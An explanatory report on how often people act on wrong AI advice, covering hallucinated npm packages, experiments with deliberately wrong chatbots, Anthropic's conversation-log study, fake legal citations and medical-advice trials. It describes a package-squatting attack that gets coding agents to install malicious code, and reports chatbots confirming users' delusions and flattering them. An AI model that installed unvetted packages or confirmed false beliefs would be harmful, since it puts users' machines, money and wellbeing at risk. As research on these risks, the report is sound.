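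Attackers are publishing packages with plausible names. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) describes a campaign that put nearly 800 malicious packages on npm in 48 hours. The packages infected Windows, Mac and Linux computers as soon as a program loaded them, installing software to steal data and control the machine remotely. The campaign's size shows how easily attackers can publish packages, but not how many developers installed one.

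Sometimes an AI agent tries to install a package that no developer chose. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, found AI tools recommending a nonexistent npm package called `react-codeshift` and registered the name. It appeared in instructions for AI agents that developers had copied into 237 projects, and agents were trying to install the package. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* traces the name to a single set of AI-written instructions that nobody had reviewed, and reports that it spread before Eriksen registered it, while DZone reports that it spread afterwards. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers have used a related attack to run their own code through popular AI assistants. When an agent installs a package, the only human check may be a permission prompt, which people often approve without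 much thought.

A developer who checks a package can sometimes spot a false one in a minute. Churchill describes an engineer at the software company Softjourn whose coding agent recommended a malicious package under an invented name. The company requires staff to check any package an AI recommends. The engineer found that the project was only a few days old and had almost no downloads, and didn't install it.

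## How often do people follow wrong advice in experiments?

In experiments where researchers deliberately gave people wrong advice, one group followed about a third of it and another followed nearly all of it. The results vary so much partly because the tasks differed and partly because researchers counted different things as following advice. Nobody appears to have counted how often developers install software packages that a language model invented.

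### A chatbot that turned bad

In the experiment closest to real action, people changed the settings of a working computer. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, asked 15 people who did not work in security to imagine that a company had hired them to work from home and sent them a new laptop, not yet set up, along with a chatbot trained to give security advice. The laptop was a virtual machine, a simulated Windows computer that runs in a window. Participants had to choose a password and set up the firewall, antivirus software, disk encryption and automatic screen lock. They thought they were testing how useful the chatbot was.

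For the first three tasks, the chatbot ran on a model that mostly gave sound advice. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice and justify it. It claimed, for instance, that modern practice no longer requires long passwords. Its directions for finding things in Windows were still accurate. The order of the tasks varied, so each task was among the last two for some participants.

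Eight of the 15 carried out all the bad advice, four carried out some of it, and three carried out none. What they did varied by task:

| Task | Bad advice | Said they trusted the chatbot | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Use three or four characters, or a familiar name | 2 of 5 | Some chose short passwords or names; one refused |
| Firewall | Open ports 20 and 21 | 3 of 6 | Several followed the advice, including two who doubted it |
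| Antivirus | Run more than one program at once | 4 of 6 | Some thought it a good idea; people who had learned otherwise ignored it |
| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | 1 of 5 | At least two left it unencrypted, and one encrypted a single folder |
| Screen lock | Turn it off, or set the longest delay | 1 of 6 | Most recognised the advice as bad; one turned the lock off |

People did best when they could picture the danger, such as a stranger sitting down at an unlocked computer. Few people know what port 21 is for. The wrong antivirus advice sounds like ordinary caution, since a second program might catch what the first one missed. Some people followed the password advice even though passwords are a familiar topic. Lit and colleagues suggest that people are used to websites having different password rules and took the advice for another set.

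Lit and colleagues also report that people completed 16 of the 30 bad-advice tasks (53%) by following the advice. This doesn't quite fit with the other count, in which eight people followed the advice on both of their tasks and four more followed some of it, because the eight alone account for all 16 tasks. The 16 may exclude tasks that people didn't finish or in which they followed only part of the advice.

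On either count, people followed the chatbot more often than they trusted it. They said they trusted it in only 11 of the 28 tasks with a trust rating. One participant who opened both firewall ports said they wouldn't trust a chatbot to help an average person set up a computer securely. Another had never configured a firewall and followed the instructions with "little confidence in their correctness". This is overreliance without overtrust, as this report uses the terms. These people had a task to finish and no other source of help, so they followed the instructions despite their doubts.

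Participants also seem to have judged the chatbot by the parts of its advice they could check. One person's trust rating went up during the screen lock task, apparently because the chatbot had correctly described where to find the setting. Another lost all trust in it after trying its firewall directions in the wrong program. Beginners could often test only the directions to a setting, and accurate directions are no evidence that changing the setting is wise.

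The 53% is a very rough figure. Eight of the 15 participants followed all the advice, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 27% to 79%. The researchers also lost the computer logs for three participants and had to rely on what those people reported. The conditions of the experiment probably raised the rate. Participants were using a computer that wasn't theirs, and they couldn't look anything up because it had no internet connection. The instructions told them to ask the chatbot and to base their choices on its advice, and they knew that researchers were watching. A new employee with a company chatbot might be in much the same position, though.

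### Puzzles with planted wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often people followed wrong advice, using far more people but a less realistic task. They used seven questions from a test in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

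In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, next to each question. The second group could ignore it. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they gave ChatGPT's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong, so they could tell right answers from wrong ones, but not well. They were also more confident than people who worked alone (77% compared with 65%), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

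The 79.8% became the headline figure. Tangermann gives it alongside the 92.7% in *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them*. But it covers only the questions where people chose to consult the chatbot. Of all the questions where the chatbot would have been wrong, people consulted it on 52.8% and followed its advice on about 42%.

The 79.8% also includes people who would have made the same mistake alone, since the planted answers were the ones that people tend to think of themselves. The group without the chatbot makes it possible to estimate how many errors the chatbot caused:

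| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| Chatbot set to be right | 71.0% | 29.0% |
| Chatbot set to be wrong | 31.5% | 68.5% |

A chatbot set to be wrong raised the error rate by 14.3 percentage points (68.5 minus 54.2), averaged over all questions, including those where nobody opened the chat. People opened it on 52.8% of questions. If an unopened chat window had no effect, the chatbot caused about 27 extra errors for every 100 wrong answers that people looked at (14.3 divided by 0.528).

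Out of 100 people who saw a wrong answer, about 80 gave it, but only about 27 were wrong because of it. Most of the others who gave it would probably have been wrong anyway. The wrong-advice following rate is therefore about 80%, and this is the figure to use in a formula for gross harm. For estimating the harm that the model caused, 27% is closer to the right figure.

The chatbot's right answers helped people more than its wrong answers hurt them. It was wrong half the time, but people who had it still got about 51% of the questions right overall, compared with 46% for those without it.

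People followed wrong answers at similar rates in the later experiments. In the second, with 485 people, those who looked at a wrong answer followed it 74.6% of the time with no time limit and 72.3% with 30 seconds per question. In the third, with 450 people, the rate was 80.0% under ordinary conditions but 57.7% when people were paid for right answers and got immediate feedback.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

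Someone who is unsure about a command or a dose can often avoid harm by waiting until they know more. The puzzle experiments didn't measure this choice, but *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) did, in five experiments with 3,132 people. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants typed their own answers and could always say that they didn't know.

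The comparison group had no AI. In the first four experiments, the other group could request an answer to each question from Step 3.5 Flash, a model by the Chinese company StepFun. In the last experiment, the answer appeared automatically. The researchers picked questions that this model nearly always got wrong, so they didn't have to plant errors with hidden instructions. After the first experiment, they replaced the live model with one of three answers it had given earlier.

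The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that, in these experiments, "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. All three comparisons are real but come from different experiments. The "I don't know" figures are from the second experiment, which had 310 people. The accuracy figures pool the groups with no money at stake, and the confidence figures are from the only experiment that measured confidence. In that experiment, only 17% of answers in the comparison group were "I don't know", perhaps because rating their confidence encouraged people to guess. With AI, the share was between 1% and 6% in every experiment when no money was at stake.

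The last experiment shows most clearly what replaced the "I don't know" answers. These are the results for the groups with no money at stake, with the wrong answers worked out by subtraction:

| | No AI | AI answer shown automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 27% | 7% |
| "I don't know" | 35% | 1% |
| Wrong | 38% | 92% |

The share of wrong answers more than doubled. Some of the additional wrong answers came from people who would otherwise have said they didn't know, and others from people who would have answered correctly.

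Marcoccia and colleagues don't report how often people copied the AI's answer, but people's scores suggest they often did. At least two of the 18 stored answers, a white football kit and a green turtle, would have counted as right under the researchers' marking rules, so someone who copied every answer would have scored about 11% on average. People with AI scored between 7% and 11%, though other combinations of copying and guessing could give similar scores.

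Participants had little reason to be careful. The questions were about details such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and even in the versions with money at stake, participants gained or lost only 10 cents per question. They also had no warning that the model was bad at this kind of question. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, the models often answered correctly, but all three got the hardest question wrong. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to unusually bad advice, not how often current models mislead people about films.

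### An adviser that keeps being wrong

In ordinary use, people often consult the same chatbot many times and may learn to distrust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using conversations instead of single answers. In the first of their four experiments, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an "advisor", OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. The students knew the advisor might be wrong and learned the right answer after each conversation.

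For 37 of the students, the adviser argued for the wrong answer in all of the first four conversations. In two of the four, it contradicted a right answer that the student had been especially sure of. When this happened in the first conversation, 56% of students gave up their right answer, compared with 35% in the fourth. This is a stricter measure than the one in the puzzle experiments, because it counts only students who had the right answer before the adviser argued against it. But the adviser contradicted such an answer for only about half of the 37 students in any one conversation, so each percentage is based on about 20 people or fewer.

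The fifth conversation was about a question that the student had been very unsure of, and the adviser argued against the student's answer whether or not that answer was right. The adviser persuaded 61% of students, even though they had just seen it fail four times. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, because the students had been close to guessing.

Another group had an adviser that was right in the first four conversations. When it then argued for a false answer, it persuaded 23 of 24 students. Of these conditions, this one is probably the closest to everyday use, where a model is usually right and only occasionally wrong. However, the group was small, and the students had also been unsure of these questions.

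In the fourth experiment, participants adopted AI advisers' answers 83% of the time and human advisers' answers 65% of the time. These figures include good advice, so they don't show how much worse people are at rejecting a machine's errors than a human's.

### Following advice halfway

People can follow some advice partially. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 400 employed adults in South Korea whose workplace pensions let them choose the investments. In spring 2024, each participant divided an imaginary pension balance among 11 products, then saw an AI system's recommendation and could change their allocation. A simulation of the chosen portfolio determined a bonus of up to 30,000 won (about $22).

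Participants were randomly assigned to see either an aggressive recommendation from GPT-4 Turbo or a conservative one from GPT-4o, with half in each group. After seeing it, 81% changed their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation. On average they made about half of the suggested change.

To measure how much the advice mattered, Choi and colleagues placed each final portfolio on a scale from 0 (the conservative recommendation) to 1 (the aggressive one). The two groups would have ended up 1 apart if everyone had copied the advice and about 0 apart if everyone had ignored it. They ended up 0.37 apart. For example, the aggressive recommendation put 40 percentage points more of the balance into high-risk products than the conservative one did, and the people who saw it ended up with about 14 points more in those products than the other group.

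These people gave their own judgment much more weight than participants in the puzzle and film experiments seem to have given theirs. They had made a choice before they saw the advice, they had the same table of returns and risks that the model used, and the task resembled a decision they faced in real life. Any of these might explain the difference.

The experiment doesn't measure how often people follow wrong advice, because neither recommendation was wrong. The right amount of risk depends on the person. Keeping one's own choice wasn't necessarily good judgment either. Although 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommendation, this was true of only 3%.

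Partial following is also possible only for some kinds of advice. Someone who moves halfway towards a risky portfolio takes on only part of the extra risk, but someone advised to run a command that deletes their home directory either runs it or doesn't.

### Why no single rate applies elsewhere

The experiments differ on nearly everything that might affect whether someone follows bad advice:

| Study | Task | Stakes | Model's accuracy | Chance to check | Following rate |
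|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit and colleagues | Security settings | None; not their computer | Good for three tasks, bad for two | No internet | 53% of bad-advice tasks |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | Trick questions | None | Right about half the time | Could work out the answer | 79.8% of the wrong answers people looked at |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Film details | None, or 10 cents a question | Almost always wrong | Not recorded | Not reported |
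| Jones and colleagues, first experiment | Two-choice questions | None | Wrong in the first four conversations | Could question the adviser; saw the right answer afterwards | 56%, falling to 35% |
| Choi and colleagues | Pension choices | Bonus of up to about $22 | No single right answer | Same data as the model | About half of the suggested change, among those who made one |

The percentages in the last column shouldn't be averaged, because they use two definitions that would give different results for the same behaviour. The 79.8% covers only people who consulted the chatbot, including those who would have been wrong without it. The 56% and 35% cover only people who started with the right answer.

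The choice of questions may matter even more. The students whose adviser was always wrong followed its advice 35% of the time on a question they were sure about and 61% of the time on the next one, which they were unsure about. People presumably consult chatbots mostly about things they don't know, which suggests that the higher figure is more relevant. But researchers pick questions that are likely to mislead people, and much of the bad advice people receive in daily life may be easier to recognise.

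People's experience with the model also affects how often they follow wrong advice. In all of these experiments except the pension study, at least some participants saw far more wrong answers than a user of a good current model would. This gives people more chances to become suspicious, but only if they find out that the answers are wrong. Jones and colleagues report that when people received no feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and one that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time, so they hadn't learned which one to trust. Someone who opens a firewall port on a chatbot's advice may not get any feedback for years.

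The experiments also differ in what people have to do. The share of Anthropic's testers who approved a dangerous command (86.4%) is higher than any rate in the table, but these testers were clicking through a prompt in the middle of other work and hadn't asked for advice.

The best evidence that results don't carry over from one subject to another comes from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports a much larger experiment by researchers at Google DeepMind. The researchers recruited 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to push one side of a choice about public policy, investments or food supplements. Others read cards that favoured one side. Everyone could then commit part of a small bonus to their choice, for example by investing it or by giving it up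 for a trial of a supplement.

Conversations with the model made people more likely than the cards did to put money into the investment, but they had no detectable effect on spending on supplements or on donations to a political cause. In one condition of the supplement study, the model was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference that people already had. Results also differed by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States. The model was arguing for one side of an open question, so these aren't rates of following wrong advice. But if the same model can influence what people do with their money in one area and not in another, a rate measured with trick questions is a poor guide to how many people would change their medication.

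## Do people act on a chatbot's advice in their own lives?

Most people in a large British trial said they had followed a chatbot's advice about their health, career or relationships. Nearly all of that advice was sound, so the trial doesn't show how many would have followed bad advice. Evidence about people who came to harm has to come from other sources, such as conversation logs and court records.

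### The British trial

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, ran the trial in July 2025. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2,302 participants as broadly representative of UK adults. Each participant chose one of the three subjects and answered questions about it, such as whether they often had difficulty sleeping. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to nine groups. People in eight groups spent 20 minutes discussing a problem of their own with OpenAI's GPT-4o, while those in the ninth, the comparison group, talked to it about a hobby or interest. The researchers told participants to treat the advice with caution. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants reported whether they had followed it.

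| Participants | Said they followed the advice |
|---|---|
| All eight groups that discussed a problem | 75.6% |
| Chatbot had the person's details and questionnaire answers | 77.7% |
| Chatbot did not have them | 73.6% |
| People who rated their problem as very severe | 62% |
| People who received high-stakes advice | Over 60% |
| Comparison group (hobbies) | 59.5% |

The researchers also varied how much the chatbot's instructions emphasised safety and how specific its advice should be, but neither made a detectable difference.

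The comparison group's result suggests that even a small action counted as following advice. In a chat about gardening, a chatbot will probably recommend a plant, and someone who buys it has followed its advice. Much of the advice in the other groups may have been equally easy to follow. Nobody observed what people did, so the figures depend on their memory and honesty, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Others may have been planning to exercise more or talk to their manager anyway. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show how many people would have done these things without one.

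Luettgau and colleagues are most concerned that people followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. A model rated the stakes by how consequential the advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. But it rated only the most important piece of advice in each conversation, whereas participants reported whether they had followed the conversation's advice in general. If the chatbot advised someone to change careers and get more sleep, they could have just gone to bed earlier and still answered yes. Most people also discussed fairly low-stakes problems. The result gives reason to doubt that people become much more careful when the stakes rise, but it doesn't show that six in ten would make a life-changing decision because a chatbot recommended it.

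### How safe the advice was

A second model checked every message for harmful advice before the participant saw it. The researchers had trained this model on advice that doctors, career coaches and relationship counsellors had rated for harm. If it flagged a message, GPT-4o wrote a new one. The researchers later reviewed the flagged messages, and those they judged potentially harmful made up 0.09% of all messages. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants, or just under 1%, would have seen at least one.

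This rate is low, but it leaves out any harmful messages the filter missed. The filter was 96% accurate at separating clearly safe examples from clearly harmful ones, but borderline advice is harder to judge. Even the professionals often disagreed about how harmful an answer was.

The trial doesn't measure how often people follow wrong advice, because the filter removed the bad advice it found. People may be good at rejecting bad advice about their own lives, which they know better than film details or firewall ports, but the trial's 75.6% result would have been about the same if they were bad at it.

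### Whether the advice helped

People who discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being straight afterwards than people who discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. In every group, roughly 6% to 8% of people had noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety than at the start, so there was no sign that personal advice made worsening more common.

People who followed the advice reported more improvement than those who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed advice about hobbies. The most likely explanation is that people who are ready to make a change both follow advice and feel better. The trial covered a single short conversation in a general population, so it provides little evidence about someone in a crisis who consults a chatbot every night for months.

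### How Anthropic studied conversations that nobody read

Conversation logs can include such people. In January 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer website, all from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. To protect users' privacy, the researchers used a tool called Clio, in which models read the conversations and people see only totals and summaries:

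1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. It also removed users with malicious intent.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion.
3. The larger model wrote a short description of what the user and Claude had done.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without identifying anyone.

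Severe ratings were rare. Anthropic gives these rates in its own summary of the study:

| What the conversation might distort | Example of a severe case | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user relies on Claude to decide what is right and wrong | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

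A severe rating means that a conversation could easily lead to harm, whether or not it did. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe, the highest share of any topic, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software.

Most people keep more control than these cases suggest. Anthropic (2026) later let Stanford researchers analyze about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 with the same tool. In over half, people gave Claude work that affected others or was hard to undo. But in nearly three-quarters of the conversations, people set the direction themselves, and they usually adapted what Claude wrote.

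### What harm looked like in the logs

Opus also found signs that a person had come to believe something false because of the conversation in 0.048% of conversations (about 720). It found signs that a person had acted on the conversation in a way that didn't fit their own values in 0.018% (about 270).

In one group of about 50 conversations, people had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies, such as intelligence agencies watching them. Some cancelled subscriptions, sent confrontational messages or ended relationships. Others in the study filed documents, moved home or confronted the supposed conspirators. The summary lists financial losses, legal trouble and damage to health among the consequences.

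In another group of about 50, people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or advised on, and many regretted it immediately. Some recipients blocked the senders. The model supplied phrases in the summary such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition" as illustrations, so they may not be anyone's exact words.

### Why the count misses harm

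The main sign of a harmful action was regret, which the study could detect only if the person expressed it in the same conversation. Someone who resigns in December on Claude's advice and regrets it in March will probably tell a friend or start a new conversation, so the study would miss their regret.

Other people never realise that anything went wrong. Most of those who acted on a false belief still held it at the end of the conversation. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, people who showed signs of such beliefs rated Claude more positively than average. The study found no one who had acted on a distorted value judgment, but Sharma and colleagues don't conclude that no one did. A person can take years to recognise that they ended a friendship for reasons that weren't really their own.

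### Why a label isn't proof of harm

The classifier's only information about a user's life is what the user types. If Claude calls someone's partner manipulative and the user leaves, the transcript can't show whether the partner was manipulative. Regret is also ambiguous evidence of harm, since a user may regret sending a reasonable message that ended a relationship. Anthropic says it cannot directly confirm harm from these conversations.

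The researchers compared the model's ratings with people's ratings on a test set, and more than 95% were within one severity level of each other. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a moderate rating counts as agreeing with a severe one. About 6,100 conversations had a moderate rating for distorted beliefs and about 1,100 had a severe one. If one in ten of the moderate conversations belonged in the severe group, the severe count would rise by more than half.

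False alarms are also a problem because regretted actions are so rare. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000 as showing signs of a regretted action (an invented rate), that would produce about 150 false alarms, more than half of the 270 or so conversations it flagged. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably lower bounds. This is plausible, because so much regret goes unrecorded, but it depends on there being few false alarms.

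Some labels were clearly wrong. The category for people who treat Claude as a master also included people who made Claude call them "Master". Anthropic has since acknowledged that the tool is sensitive to how researchers word their questions, and that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

The study also leaves out much of the harm that this report covers. It excluded purely technical conversations, so someone who lost their files to a bad command probably wouldn't count. The results are also for one company's models in late 2025. Anthropic reports that a later model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor in conversations about relationships, so the rates may have changed.

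### Lawyers who file invented citations

Courts keep much better records of one kind of mistake, in which lawyers support their arguments by citing plausible earlier decisions that a language model invented. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research in an injury claim against an airline. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that they cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court and the other side questioned them, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake decision.

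Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions about such material. It had about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,455 by 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Some of the growth may come from Charlotin finding older decisions, but most of it probably comes from new ones.

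Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 are from the United States. By Vaquill's count, people representing themselves were responsible for 885 of the American cases, and 587 involved a lawyer. Some of these people may not have opened a chatbot. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior prosecutor in England who cited an imaginary case, which the newspaper understands came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

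### What the courts did

Many decisions end in a warning, particularly for people without a lawyer. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, though these sums include the other side's legal costs as well as fines. Lawyers who admitted the mistake quickly tended to get off more lightly:

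| Case | How the lawyer responded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keaau Development v. Lawrence (Hawaii, 2025) | Admitted not checking the citation | $100 |
| Garner v. Kadince (Utah, 2025) | Admitted fault and cooperated | Client refund, other side's costs and a $1,000 donation |
| Fletcher v. Experian (federal, 2026) | Was not forthcoming | $2,500 |
| Lnu v. Blanche (federal, 2026) | Corrected the filing without disclosing the use of AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension |
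| People v. Crabill (Colorado, 2023) | Falsely blamed an intern | Suspension of a year and a day, with 90 days served |

Relying on a chatbot's false output can also harm other people. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes an appeal that included police testimony ChatGPT had invented. The court fined the lawyer, but the client's murder conviction was at stake. In New York, a judge ended a case over false citations and then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. People who represent themselves can also lose claims. In one example Charlotin lists, the court dismissed a Mississippi woman's claims against an officer, partly because she had relied on invented cases.

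### Why courts catch this mistake

An invented court decision is easy to check, because a search of a legal database usually settles whether it exists. Opposing lawyers also have a strong reason to look, since exposing a fake can help them win. In the Utah case, they showed that one citation existed only in ChatGPT's output. Judges check too, and one in Israel noticed a made-up quotation from her own earlier judgment. Whoever filed the document has to answer for it, and the court usually explains what happened in a public decision.

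Private life rarely has these checks. When someone messages their sister on a chatbot's advice, nobody gains by examining the message, and no database shows whether sending it was a mistake.

Courts are also much better at catching fake decisions than bad reasoning. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, warns about AI-written arguments that cite no fake decisions but "quietly hurt the client". Spotting such an argument requires someone who understands the client's case.

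The database doesn't measure how often lawyers rely too much on AI. It leaves out fakes that nobody noticed and those that lawyers caught and deleted before filing. It also isn't always certain that AI produced the fakes. In 321 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, the use of AI is recorded only as implied. National Magazine (2026) reports similar uncertainty in Canada, where courts found or presumed that AI was responsible in 102 of 138 decisions about fictitious citations.

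### What a trial, logs and court records can each show

| | Trial | Conversation logs | Court records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is included | A cross-section of UK adults | Claude users in one week | People whose false citations a court noticed |
| Was the advice bad? | Almost never | A model's judgment | Usually easy to verify |
| Did the person act? | They said so | Only if they mentioned it | Yes, the filing is on record |
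| What happened next? | Well-being after two to three weeks | Only what the person wrote | Rulings and sanctions |
| What rate does it give? | Following mostly sound advice | Conversations with signs of harm | None |

The trial's 75.6% and the logs' 0.018% are compatible. The trial figure is a share of people, most of whom received harmless advice and were later asked about it. The log figure is a share of all conversations, including those with no advice, and it includes only cases where the person volunteered what had happened. Court records come closest to documenting every step from a false answer to a loss, but they cover only people who got caught.

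## What has happened when people acted on chatbot advice about their health?

In the largest experiment so far, people who used a chatbot chose the right level of medical care about as often as people who used their usual sources. Outside experiments, one man poisoned himself with a salt substitute that a chatbot had suggested, and people have filed lawsuits blaming chatbots for several deaths. These cases show how chatbot advice can lead to harm, but nobody knows how often it does.

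### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right response to each. Participants imagined they were the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. Four other doctors decided which conditions were relevant.

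The researchers randomly gave people one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or told them to use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. They collected 600 responses from each of the four groups. They also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition, working alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
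| Named a relevant condition, talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right level of care, working alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People who used the models did much worse than the models did alone, naming a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases. The comparison group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one, which works out to a little under half of cases. People with and without a chatbot did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. Across all four groups, only 43% of responses on the level of care were right.

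Choosing the right level of care matters more for safety than naming the condition. Someone with bleeding around the brain needs an ambulance, whatever they think is wrong. In the trial, chatbots neither helped nor hurt people's choice of care. The university's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026), quotes Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead medical practitioner, warning that asking a model about symptoms "can be dangerous". That is true, but the trial suggests that searching the web is about equally dangerous. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

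One reason to think the chatbots did some harm is that the comparison group was 1.57 times more likely than the chatbot users to name a condition the doctors had listed as especially serious. A person who stays at home without knowing what to watch for may take longer to notice that they are getting worse, although the trial didn't test this.

### Where the right answer got lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario and 69% of the time in conversation with participants. Participants named one in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time, so the larger drop came between the conversation and the final answer. Even when a relevant condition had come up in the conversation, participants listed one no more than about half the time.

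Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see why. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of these people mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. A doctor would normally ask for the missing details, since patients often don't know which symptoms matter. Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which steered the model away from other explanations.

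Small differences in wording could change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was correctly told to get emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The models also mixed good suggestions with bad ones. They mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, barely better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. One participant relied on the AI seeming "pretty confident". In two of the 30 conversations, the model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones when the person supplied more detail. In another, it recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number, although the study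 was British.

Some people caught mistakes and steered the conversation back. But the problem in this trial was mostly that many people failed to use correct advice, whereas in the experiments with planted errors people followed wrong advice too readily. GPT-4o chose the right level of care 64.7% of the time when it had the full facts, so anyone who gave it those facts and followed its recommendation would probably have done better than the average participant.

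### Why exam scores didn't predict this

Developers often test medical models on questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios, and the models usually passed. For several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right. An exam question supplies all the relevant facts and usually asks for one answer from a short list, so it removes both steps where people went wrong.

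The researchers also had models play patients. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both far more often than real people did. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. A company that tested its chatbot only in this way would overestimate how well it helps people and would learn little about which scenarios confuse them.

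The trial has two big limitations. Participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, whereas a person with a real headache knows more about it, cares more and may be frightened. The models were also old by the time the paper appeared on 9 February 2026, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o four days later. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but the models in this trial could already identify the relevant conditions. Users would benefit most from a model that asks better questions and gives one clear recommendation about what to do next. Only a trial with real people can show whether newer models do this well enough.

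### How often the answers themselves are dangerous

An answer can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out. *First, Do NOHARM* (David Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 models on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Medical experts rated the harm or benefit of 4,249 possible next steps, such as ordering a test or starting a treatment. The researchers then checked which of these each model recommended and which it missed.

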